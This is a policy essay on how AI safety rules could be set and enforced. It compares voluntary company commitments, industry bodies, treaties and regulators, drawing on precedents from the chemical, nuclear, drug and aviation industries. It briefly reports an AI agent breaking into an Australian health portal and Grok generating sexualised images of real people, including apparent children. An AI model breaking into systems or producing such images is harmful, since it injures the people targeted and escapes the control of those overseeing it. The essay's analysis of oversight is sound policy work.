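Companies began making eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House in July 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman et al., 2025) used a detailed scoring scheme to assess all 16 companies that had signed by then, counting only what each had disclosed publicly. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

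These scores measure disclosure, which is not quite the same as good conduct. A company could guard its weights very well and still score zero by saying nothing about it, and there are sensible reasons not to describe one's defences in detail. A company could also score well and act poorly. OpenAI had the highest score, yet in 2026 it took 29 days after recording the Medicare breach to tell the agency it had harmed. The study shows that, for about half of the companies' promises, an outsider can't confirm that they were kept, so the chance of detection in the earlier arithmetic is low.

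The record on the Seoul commitments is similar. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers 12 developers, all of them Seoul signatories, so at least 12 of the 20 signatories have published a framework. The 12 include none of the three Chinese signatories. The count also includes thin policies alongside detailed ones, and it doesn't show whether companies follow them. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises because it had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public weeks before it published safety information. Google said it had kept its promises. No one had the authority to settle the dispute, so it went no further.

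The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group that wants much stricter limits on AI, asks independent experts to grade the leading developers. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind got a C. The other five companies (xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba) each got some form of D. Given its aims, the institute may well choose harsh criteria, so the grades are more useful for comparing companies than for judging any one of them. The three companies with the highest grades are the same three that went on to plan SAFA.

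*The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a finding by the research group Concordia AI that only five of the ten leading Chinese developers published safety test results with any release in the past year. This is an easy standard to meet, since results for a single release are enough. Chinese companies have still shown some concern for safety. In December 2024, 17 of them signed safety commitments through a national industry alliance, and monthly output of Chinese papers on frontier safety rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. The companies' promises are much like those of Western companies, and outsiders have similar trouble confirming that they keep them.

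### The chemical industry's warning

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The whole chemical industry lost public trust, much as every AI developer came under suspicion after the incidents of 2026. In the United States the industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that committed its members to codes of conduct on pollution, safety and dealings with local communities. In its first decade the programme had no outside inspectors, and the association did not expel members for doing badly.

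King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, examined whether Responsible Care reduced pollution. They used the US government's Toxics Release Inventory, to which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals, to follow some 3,600 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity and measured how far each facility's emissions were above or below the level they estimated for its size and industry. Then they compared firms in Responsible Care with those outside it.

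Members turned out to be dirtier than comparable non-members, and they improved more slowly after the programme began.

King and Lenox explain this by what a firm gains from joining. If the public can't see how individual members behave, all members share one reputation. A heavy polluter improves its reputation by joining, while a clean firm gains little and may even be hurt by the association. Membership requires little if nobody checks, so the firms with the most to hide have the most reason to join. They then have no reason to improve, because they benefit from the group's reputation whether or not they do. The study can't rule out every other explanation, since firms chose whether to join and may have differed in ways the data don't record. But Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used methods meant to address that problem and found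 an even worse result. Participating firms' factories emitted about 16 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent factories outside the programme.

The same two economists found that accidents did fall at participating firms' factories. The difference makes sense because an explosion is hard to hide, expensive for the firm and embarrassing for the whole industry, while a slow improvement in emissions is nearly invisible. Voluntary codes may therefore work better on AI failures that resemble explosions, such as a model breaking into a government website, than on gradual ones, such as testing that gets a little shorter with each release.

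So far AI companies have not followed the first part of the chemical pattern. SAFA's founders are the better performers, and some weaker companies are not members. This could change if membership becomes valuable, for example because banks or governments start to buy only from members. Companies with poor safety practices would then want to join, and their rivals would have little incentive to expose them if a scandal would hurt every member.

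### Why the nuclear industry did better

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US operators founded after the Three Mile Island accident, is the usual example of self-regulation that works. Its inspectors, many of them on loan from other operators, visit each plant about every two years and give it a grade. Chief executives hear one another's grades at a private meeting, which embarrasses those with the lowest grades. Safety at American plants improved greatly over the following decades. INPO was not solely responsible, because the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its own rules in the same period.

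The operators had unusually strong reasons to police one another. By law, every reactor operator in the country must help pay for an accident if the damage exceeds the plant's own insurance. The industry's mutual insurer also requires its members to belong to INPO. With only a few dozen operators, a badly run plant could not go unnoticed, and the regulator could close it.

A case from the 1980s suggests how much the regulator mattered. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's own safety body, had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the company a harsh assessment for its board to read, and the two top executives soon left. INPO's private criticism had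 been accurate, but the company acted on it only after the government closed the plant.

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Chemical firms, first decade | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm's failure costs the others | Yes, in money and reputation | In reputation | In reputation |
| Few firms | Yes | No | Few at the frontier, more just behind it |
| Members see how each one performs | Yes, through inspections and grades | No | Not yet |
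| A regulator can act if the group fails | Yes, by closing a plant | Partly, but no link to the programme | In the EU, and partly in some US states |
| Firms compete for the same customers | Hardly | Yes | Yes, intensely |

AI developers share a reputation, but no law makes Google pay when an OpenAI agent damages a victim's systems. A failure at OpenAI may even help Google by sending it customers. An insurance pool that every developer had to pay into would change that incentive, and could do so without agreement on a complete definition of safety.

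These three companies are few enough to watch each other closely, which should help them keep a common rule. But unlike INPO's members, they are not the whole industry, and a rule that applies only to them gives customers a reason to go elsewhere.

Government backing in the United States is limited but growing. Several bills in Congress would require audits and testing but have yet to become law, according to Tam's November summary in *United States*. States have gone further, with California's law in force since January 2026, New York's taking effect in January 2027, and Illinois requiring yearly independent audits from 2028. Companies therefore face a weaker threat of regulation from the federal government than from the states, although a federal threat would matter most.

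People who recommend INPO as a model most often forget to account for competition. In the 1980s most American electricity companies had regional monopolies, so their engineers could help each other run reactors better without losing customers. An AI company that lets a rival's experts examine its unreleased model may be giving away its lead. SAFA could avoid this by using auditors who work for none of its members. This is a good reason for it to certify auditors, but also a reason to doubt that it can copy INPO's peer inspections.

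### Who gets to write the rule

The sharpest criticism of the plan came on 13 September from Cohere, a competing Canadian developer that sells AI systems to banks and defence ministries, in an essay by its chief executive, Aidan Gomez. Gomez agrees that AI needs safety rules but objects to "a handful of select, market-dominant AI companies from Silicon Valley" writing them for the world while also deciding how fast the technology develops, an arrangement he calls a cartel.

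Gomez's main precedent is the credit-rating industry. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave three firms official status as raters of bonds, without publishing what other firms would have to do to qualify. The sellers of the bonds paid for the ratings. The Commission recognised a few more firms over the next twenty-five years, but mergers brought the number back to three, and those three went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. SAFA's plan carries a similar risk. If SAFA certifies auditors and AI companies pay them, the auditors will depend on the companies they judge and on a body that those companies control. The precedent is a weaker argument against industry acting without government, because a regulator granted the official status that kept competitors out.

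Even a fair rule can favour large firms, because following it costs a small company as much as a large one. If audits and paperwork cost $20 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion, but 10 percent for one with sales of $200 million. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a polemical newsletter article, makes this argument about the White House accord, whose signatories already have the safety teams and board committees the accord calls for. According to the newsletter, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson has described the companies' safety campaign as a strategy for shutting out competitors. An official with that opinion is unlikely to help the companies, whether or not competition law permits their plans.

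Cohere has a commercial interest in keeping its costs down, but it isn't opposed to common commitments. It signed the Seoul commitments and the Paris call, in which governments and smaller developers also took part. This suggests that Gomez's complaint really is about who takes part, and that SAFA could answer much of it by changing its membership rules.

Meta's objection is harder to meet because Zuckerberg rejects any joint body, so offering Meta a role in one would not satisfy him. His opposition also helped block the federal body that could have required Meta to take part, leaving only a voluntary group that Meta can ignore.

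Some developers of open-weight models worry instead that they will have no say in standards that suit companies running models on their own servers. They could not meet a requirement to monitor every user, for instance, if anyone can download the model. In one respect, though, SAFA needs their cooperation less than Meta's or OpenAI's, because its testers could download an open-weight model, assess it without asking, and publish the result for customers to act on.

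Chinese companies are absent by design, because Amodei proposed that frontier companies in democracies agree on standards. Their absence makes agreement easier but limits what it can achieve across borders, since a customer in Brazil or Kenya can choose a Chinese model whose developer follows none of SAFA's rules. Countries without leading developers also have reason to be uneasy. Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* predicts that the leading government institutes will endorse the major laboratories' standards. India is one of the largest AI markets, but the article says the country has no body devoted to testing the laboratories' models, or the standards themselves, for Indian languages and conditions.

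### The case for starting with the leading companies

Supporters of the plan answer that the people who know how to test frontier models mostly work for the companies that build them. Hassabis, whose proposal in July led to SAFA, argued that a standards body would need substantial money, mainly from industry, "to attract world-class technical talent" and pay for large-scale testing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The US testing centre's budget of $10 million a year strongly supports his argument. Traditional international standards organisations include more countries and have procedures that people trust, but they work slowly and do best when experts already largely agree, which they don't yet on frontier testing.

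This argument is persuasive about who should draft the standards, but it has much less bearing on who should approve them or decide which companies they apply to. Engineers from OpenAI may be the best people to describe how to test for hacking ability, but that doesn't make them the right people to decide whether Cohere needs a test.

The other reply is that a standard soon is better than an ideal one that never arrives. If SAFA starts work early in 2027, it could have auditors' qualifications ready well before the first Illinois audits in 2028. But governments may yet produce a standard of their own. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that in November, experts appointed by California's governor recommended that the state itself set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development. If governments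 do act, the alternatives are an industry standard now and a public one a year or two later, and a lot depends on whether the industry standard helps or hinders the public one.

Voluntary rules among companies could help or hinder legislation. Legislators might welcome rules that companies have already tried. They might also decide that the problem is under control, or copy the industry's text into law along with any advantages it gives the companies that wrote it. The White House accord says that its measures "may make sense to codify into laws and regulations".

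The companies seem right to go ahead, because the existing promises are so hard to check that even a modest standard would be an improvement. The chemical industry's experience suggests that, from the start, SAFA should publish its criteria before applying them to anyone, give developers outside the founding group a vote on them, and report each member's audit results by name. A single seal of approval for all members would give the weakest the same cover that Responsible Care gave polluters.

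## Getting governments to agree on a common rule

SAFA, the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, would have no power over a company that stayed out. Governments have power over any company that operates or sells on their territory, so many people want them to agree on the rules first. But governments can stay out of an agreement too, and nobody can make the United States or China sign one.

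### Five arguments for starting with governments

AI can harm people who have no influence over the company that built it or the government that supervises that company. An OpenAI agent broke into a health insurance portal used by Australians, who could not vote in American elections and whose government had not agreed on a common rule with the American government. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, backed a call for international oversight in September, writing that "because these risks cross borders, effective safeguards will require international cooperation", in a post quoted in The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

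The best argument against a treaty is that it would take too long. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, argues that companies would carry on as before during the years it took to negotiate a global agreement. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce the laws they already have, including those against hacking, with prison terms for executives or fines in the billions. The pace of AI supports his point. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports a UN scientific panel's estimate that the length of software task AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. If that continued, it would grow between 4 and 11 times in the 14 months between the September call and the G20 summit where Britain hopes for an agreement.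 But existing laws help only where they cover the harm, and Australia's laws mostly didn't.

A second reason to involve states is that they can bind companies that refuse to cooperate. Meta can ignore SAFA, but it has to obey the EU's AI Act even though it declined to sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025.

States can also refuse, however, and the most important ones are the hardest to persuade. The UN panel found that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. To get both to join, negotiators may weaken a text until it requires nothing new. Dario Amodei of Anthropic more or less accepted this when he spoke to the UN Security Council in September. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he suggested narrow agreements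 that all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. A weak rule does little damage if countries can exceed it, but it can do a lot if they have to give up stricter laws in order to join.

The premise of the democratic argument is that how much risk a society should accept is a political choice. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, holds that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public" (Smout and Piper, *UK PM Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI*). OpenAI's release of Astra is good evidence for this concern, because the company both set the standard and judged its own model by it.

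But many of the UN's 193 members are not democracies, and governments can use "safety" as a reason to censor, as China does in its rules on political content. Companies can also capture the process. France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and others to lunch with the G7 leaders at Évian in June 2026, and a new UN-linked commission of about 44 members includes both chief executives and heads of state. Governments need these executives' knowledge, but a definition that executives and diplomats settle between them has much less democratic authority than one that a parliament has debated. Democratic authority is therefore a better argument for national laws than for treaties.

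Companies would also benefit from a common rule, because it would spare them conflicting duties. Suppose ten countries each require their own two-week test before a release. If the tests run one after another, the company waits 20 weeks, while a single test that all ten accept would take two weeks. Reporting duties already conflict, with deadlines ranging from 24 hours under one EU law to 15 days in California.

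*Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025), however, calls efforts to centralise AI governance "premature and ill-suited". Even developers don't fully understand their models, and most governments understand them less, so a single rule might well be wrong everywhere. If countries try different rules, some rules will fail, but other countries can copy the ones that work. Kerry and colleagues point to the internet, which loose groups of engineers, companies and officials run without a central regulator. They concede that the internet also spread harmful material and that engineers had to add much of its security later. That concession matters more now, because AI agents broke into real systems in 2026.

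The last argument is that only governments can negotiate with rival states, because a company like OpenAI or Tencent cannot make promises for its country. Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI both asked the Security Council for international cooperation on evaluating models.

Agreement is difficult because rivals also use safety for advantage. In June, Washington blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In its press release *NO SURPRISE, NO WAKE-UP CALL* (2026), the European AI Forum, an industry lobby, treated the order as proof that Europe needs its own models. The lobby would benefit from public money for European AI, but its worry is reasonable. Allies will hesitate to accept a government's view of which models are dangerous if that government can cut them off in the name of security.

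### What governments have agreed so far

Joint texts on AI are easy to overestimate because most so far are statements of concern, in which governments only acknowledge a risk. A shared definition goes further by fixing what counts as dangerous, a shared test gives every country the same way to measure it, and a binding duty obliges states or companies to act.

| Agreement | Who joined | Concern | Shared definition | Shared test | Binding duty |
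|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Yes | No | No | No |
| G7 Hiroshima code, 2023 | The G7 | Yes | No | No, only common questions | No |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Promised | No | No |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | States that ratify it | Yes | Only of an "AI system" | No | Yes, on human rights |
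| Paris statement, 2025 | About 60 countries, without the US and UK | Briefly | No | No | No |
| Delhi declaration, 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the US and China | Briefly | No | No | No |
| Call for control of frontier AI, 2026 | 20 countries and the head of the European Commission | Yes | No | No | No |
| US-China dialogue, 2026 | The US and China | Yes | No | No, but they may compare methods | No |
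| EU AI Act, 2024 | 27 countries | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |

The summits came closest to a shared definition at Seoul in May 2024, when ministers agreed to work on common thresholds for severe risk before the next summit in Paris. The Paris statement contained no thresholds. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). Governments had announced no such agreement by early December 2026.

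The Hiroshima code lists 11 actions for developers, such as testing models before release and reporting incidents. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a common set of questions about how companies follow the code, and published the first answers that April. About 20 organisations answered in the first round. Readers can compare the answers, but the OECD doesn't check them and no company has to take part. The G7 also seems to have lost interest. *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) found that the leaders' 2025 statement was mainly about growth and competitiveness. Officials updated the reporting scheme in May 2026, but the leaders' texts at Évian a month later didn't mention the Hiroshima process.

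At the UN, states have separated science from negotiation. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and presented its first report in July 2026. Its chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they feared politicising the evidence. In the same week, all 193 member states met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A global negotiation would therefore start with many governments wanting access to AI more than limits on it. The Dialogue's current mandate allows only one more meeting, in New York in May 2027.

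The broadest recent statement on frontier AI came from Finland and Norway. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), dated 21 September, the signatories make three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" by evaluators with enough access.
- Governments should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents.
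- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models cross capability thresholds.

*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries behind the call, but the list published at the launch covers 20, because two of its 21 national leaders are Finnish. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on it. *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (Anews, 2026) reported that Norway's prime minister compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency. However, the call creates no agency and specifies no thresholds.

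The first request is odd because a company can't make testing mandatory for its rivals, and only the signatories' own parliaments can. One signatory, Anthony Albanese of Australia, announced plans for binding duties 50 days later, though he would probably have moved in that direction anyway because of the Medicare breach.

The EU AI Act remains the main case in which many governments have agreed on both a definition and duties. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect in August 2026, more than five years later. The EU managed this with a parliament, majority voting and a court, none of which exists for the world as a whole.

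### Why the United States refuses

The United States signed the Bletchley and Seoul texts under President Biden, but under President Trump it has objected to global rules on grounds of growth and sovereignty. In Paris, JD Vance argued that too much regulation could kill an industry just as it was taking off. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the Paris text, though Britain objected that it lacked practical clarity and said too little about national security. On sovereignty, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. In February 2026 the United States was one of two countries to vote against appointing the UN panel's members, calling the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. On 22 September, Trump told the General Assembly that his country rejected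 any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026).

The United States does sign agreements that suit it. In June 2026, it joined 34 other countries in endorsing a statement in favour of AI growth at a summit on supply chains for chips and minerals. It has three-quarters of the computing power in the largest AI machines, so it has an obvious interest in avoiding outside limits, and the administration's principles fit that interest. Still, the sovereignty objection is serious when applied to a world regulator in which rivals would have votes, though it is weaker against a common definition of an incident or a common test, which national authorities could apply themselves.

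China has founded its own World AI Cooperation Organization, which Tanner and colleagues see as an attempt to build alternative institutions. Some countries may therefore choose between two systems, which would make a single global definition of safety even less likely.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Three days after Trump's speech at the UN, the United States announced its AI dialogue with China. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesman said the two governments had already held a first discussion of AI during trade talks that month (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Their official statements match closely, but the White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Both governments promised another round in November and a channel for incidents.

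On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Such an exchange would be the first step towards a shared test that includes China, which does not belong to the network of government testing institutes. A week later the November talks were still pending and neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

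Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. This goes beyond the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. The Chinese version, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), is vaguer. In it, Xi says the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. The Chinese government also promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Days before the meeting, Washington had tightened restrictions on China's access to AI technology.

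Experts expect modest results. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on which ones to share. Chris McGuire, a former US security official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two governments can agree on. China is close enough behind the US to believe it can catch up, so both sides have a reason to avoid limits. If he is right, the other governments can't wait for a US-China agreement to build on.

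### Britain's plan for the G20

Burnham hopes to get both countries into a broader agreement. In December 2026 Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China, India and the EU. In September he told the UN that G20 members would work towards "a single set of global principles and standards". On 30 November he set out principles for a "compact", covering control, transparency, independent verification and wider benefits. Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* reports that he cited a letter from UK AISI, whose staff believe, with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could outgrow people's capacity to control them. He admitted that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027.

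Burnham's model is the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small G20 working groups agreed on principles that each country then put into its own law. G20 leaders first met that November and endorsed new international rules on bank capital two years later. That was fast for diplomacy, but the G20 had two advantages that Burnham lacks. Banks were already failing in many countries, and a long-standing committee of bank regulators could draft the rules. The closest equivalent to that committee for AI is the network of testing institutes, which does not include China and has so far avoided the hardest questions.

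Few people know what form the compact would take, according to a Politico analysis reported in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. It would need American and Chinese consent, and Politico expected little public progress at the December handover in Miami. One person familiar with the British discussions described the aim as almost a "coalition of the willing". Such a coalition would be easier to achieve than full agreement among the G20, but without the United States or China it would cover few frontier developers.

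### Grok: many governments, one service

Governments can also act separately, and the case of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, shows how well that can work. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

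| Date in 2026 | Government action | Company action |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | India gives X 72 hours to review Grok and report back | |
| 8 January | The European Commission orders X to keep documents on Grok | |
| 9 January | | X limits Grok's public image tool to paying users |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia, then Malaysia, block Grok | |
| 12 January | Britain's regulator, Ofcom, opens an investigation | |
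| 14 January | California's attorney general opens an investigation | X says it has stopped Grok editing real people into revealing clothing |
| 26 January | The Commission opens a formal investigation | |
| 3 February | French prosecutors search X's Paris offices | |

The Philippines also blocked Grok for a few days in mid-January. All three Asian countries had restored access by early February, after the company promised safeguards.

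X made its main change 12 days after India's order, before any of the investigations had finished. The bans, the threat of penalties and public disgust probably all mattered, but the timing doesn't show which mattered most. The bans themselves were fairly weak, because users could get around them with software that hides their location, and the countries that imposed them are not X's largest markets. Britain, the EU and California had more power over the company but moved more slowly towards using it.

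Separate action by governments worked as well as it did because almost every country already condemned these images, just as almost everyone at Calif and Tencent already agreed about hacking, and because X could change the service centrally. But it left gaps. X promised to block some images of real people only in places where they were illegal, so a woman's protection depended on where the user who targeted her was. And when Reuters journalists tested Grok in early February, it still produced sexualised images of people in many cases, even after the journalists said that the subjects had not consented. A common rule would have helped most with these gaps. It would have done less for speed, since governments reacted within days once the images were public, but they might not react at all to a dangerous ability that nobody outside the company can see.

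### How drug regulators agreed on definitions

Drug regulation is one of the most useful precedents for governments agreeing on common technical rules. In the 1980s a company that wanted to sell a new medicine in Europe, Japan and the United States had to repeat many tests because each regulator had different requirements. In April 1990 the regulators and industry associations of all three met in Brussels and founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH).

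Experts from regulators and companies draft each guideline together. The regulators then consult the public at home, and only they adopt the final text. Each regulator then puts it into its own rules. In October 1994, four and a half years after the first meeting, they agreed on what makes a reaction to a drug "serious". A reaction is serious if it kills the patient, threatens life, requires or prolongs a hospital stay, causes lasting disability or leads to a birth defect. The same guideline set a 7-day deadline for reporting unexpected fatal or life-threatening reactions in trials, and a 15-day deadline for other unexpected serious reactions in trials. The regulators did not agree on a common format for applications to sell a drug until 2000, and China's regulator joined only in 2017.

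Several conditions made this possible. The three founding markets bought most of the world's medicines, and their scientists largely agreed on how to test a drug. Each regulator could already keep a product off the market, so companies had a strong reason to contribute experts and accept the result. The regulators also kept their power to decide on each drug, so no government had to trust another's final judgment. ICH's critics object that companies helped draft the rules while poorer countries had very little say for the first 25 years. SAFA's critics have a similar complaint, but in ICH a public authority always made the final decision.

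Frontier AI lacks some of these conditions, notably an American regulator with the power to refuse a product. Governments could still copy the 1994 guideline. Bengio asked the Security Council for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Governments would find it much easier to agree on what counts as an incident than on what counts as a safe model, because incidents are events that have already happened. A country could accept that an AI agent's break-in at a foreign agency is "serious" without deciding whether anyone should have built the agent.

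### How aviation came to audit governments

Governments agreed on an aviation treaty first and added outside checks much later. In late 1944, 52 states spent five weeks negotiating in Chicago and signed the convention that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). ICAO adopted its first technical standards in 1948. The Soviet Union stayed away from the conference and didn't join ICAO until 1970, so the system grew for 26 years without one of the two superpowers.

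Under the convention's system of mutual recognition, each state licenses its own pilots and certifies its own aircraft, and other states have to accept those certificates if the issuing state's requirements meet ICAO's minimum standards. A state whose rules differ from a standard has to report the difference. For decades, however, ICAO did not systematically check whether states were supervising their airlines.

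In 1992, the United States began assessing whether foreign governments supervised their airlines properly. If a government failed, its airlines could not add flights to the United States. ICAO began voluntary audits of states in 1996 and made them compulsory in 1999, more than 54 years after Chicago. When ICAO's auditors found serious weaknesses in Thailand's regulator in 2015, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. ICAO lifted its warning in 2017, after Thailand overhauled its system.

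Countries could agree on aviation safety rules because each could refuse to let foreign aircraft land. A state that wanted its airlines to fly abroad had to satisfy the states at the other end of the route. Crashes also gave everyone clear evidence of failure. Governments can't block an AI model as easily when people get it over the internet, and blocking it is even harder once they have downloaded it.

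### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose to apply the aviation approach to AI. An International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies or models. It would work in four steps:

1. States agree on minimum standards for how a country should regulate advanced civilian AI.
2. Each country's own regulator applies them to the companies there.
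3. The organisation checks whether the country meets the standards and certifies it if it does.
4. Certified countries ban imports of goods that contain AI, or were made with AI, from countries without a certificate. They can also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

The trade ban gives countries a reason to join, since they would lose customers by staying out. Trager and colleagues also suggest making enforcement of the ban a condition of certification. Otherwise, each country would be tempted to keep trading and leave enforcement to others. Under this condition, a country that kept trading with an uncertified one could lose its own certificate, so states could avoid enforcing the ban only by acting together.

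National regulators would do the inspecting, so the United States would not have to let international inspectors into OpenAI. This addresses part of its objection to outside control. Countries with little expertise could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them. Trager and colleagues think states could agree on the organisation's structure within six months of a summit, though the standards would take longer. They also think a small group of states could begin before everyone was ready.

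Governments would first have to agree on standards, however, and they have not managed to. The trade ban would also be hard to enforce. A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used a model from an uncertified country to design a car part, and one product may depend on dozens of software suppliers.

The United States is the greatest problem. Its June order on AI explicitly rules out mandatory licensing, and its testing scheme is voluntary, so on current rules it might well fail certification. China requires registration and testing, so it might do better on paper, though much of its testing concerns political content. If the organisation refused to certify the United States, its members would have to give up most of the leading models and many products made with them. Few governments would do that, and Washington could retaliate by cutting off their access to models and chips first.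 But if the organisation certified the United States anyway, other countries would have little reason to take the standards seriously.

A small group could avoid some of this by starting with a less demanding standard and a milder penalty than a trade ban. To qualify, a country might have to make its developers report serious incidents to any foreign government affected, and have a regulator that can check they do. Members could then accept one another's tests, while developers from other countries would have to pass a full local assessment before selling to governments or hospitals. Even if the US government stayed out, as the Soviet Union stayed out of ICAO, American companies could still choose to meet the standard to sell. California, New York and Illinois already impose some duties of this kind, so a certifier would also have to decide whether a state within a country can qualify on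 its own.

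## Giving a rule force: auditors, supervised industry bodies and public regulators

A country that accepts another country's tests relies on somebody there to enforce the rules behind them. Enforcement requires a duty on companies to report, an outsider who can check their reports, a penalty that outweighs whatever a company gained by breaking the rules, and some power over developers based abroad.

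Australia had none of these when an OpenAI agent broke into its Medicare portal in June 2026. The table compares four designs that could fill these gaps.

| Design | Who must report | Who can check | Consequence of a breach | Hold over foreign companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Promise with private checks** (White House accord) | Nobody, by law | An auditor that the company picks | Embarrassment | None, unless they sign |
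| **Industry body under a public regulator** (FINRA, Google's FARO plan) | Every member | The body's examiners or approved auditors, with an agency above them | Fines, suspension or expulsion at FINRA; not specified for FARO | Those that sell in the country, if a law says so |
| **Code backed by law** (EU) | Every provider of a model with systemic risk | The European Commission and experts it appoints | Fines of up to 3 percent of turnover, or removal of the model | Those that put a model on the EU market |
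| **Licence or power to block** (proposals by Anthropic and Microsoft) | The developer, before release | A public agency, or evaluators it oversees | No release | Those that sell in the country |

### A promise with private checks

On 29 September 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House accord with President Trump. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, looking, for example, for signs that they could hack into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. A committee of independent directors reads both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

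The structure is sensible, and banks and listed companies have long used similar layers. But the accord has no penalties and no agency to supervise it. It sets no qualifications for auditors and doesn't require anyone to publish the results.

The meeting of 3 December added deadlines. Besides hiring auditors by 31 December and setting minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, the companies will announce by the end of December how they will stop models from entering other systems unexpectedly, CNA reported. They also "will aim" for their board committees to review compliance by the end of January. Outsiders can at least see when a company misses a deadline, but a company could meet them all by hiring an undemanding auditor and holding one short board meeting. The government's new Super Intelligence Force has 120 days from early October to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according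 to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Its report is due at about the time the last deadline passes, and could cover whether the companies met them.

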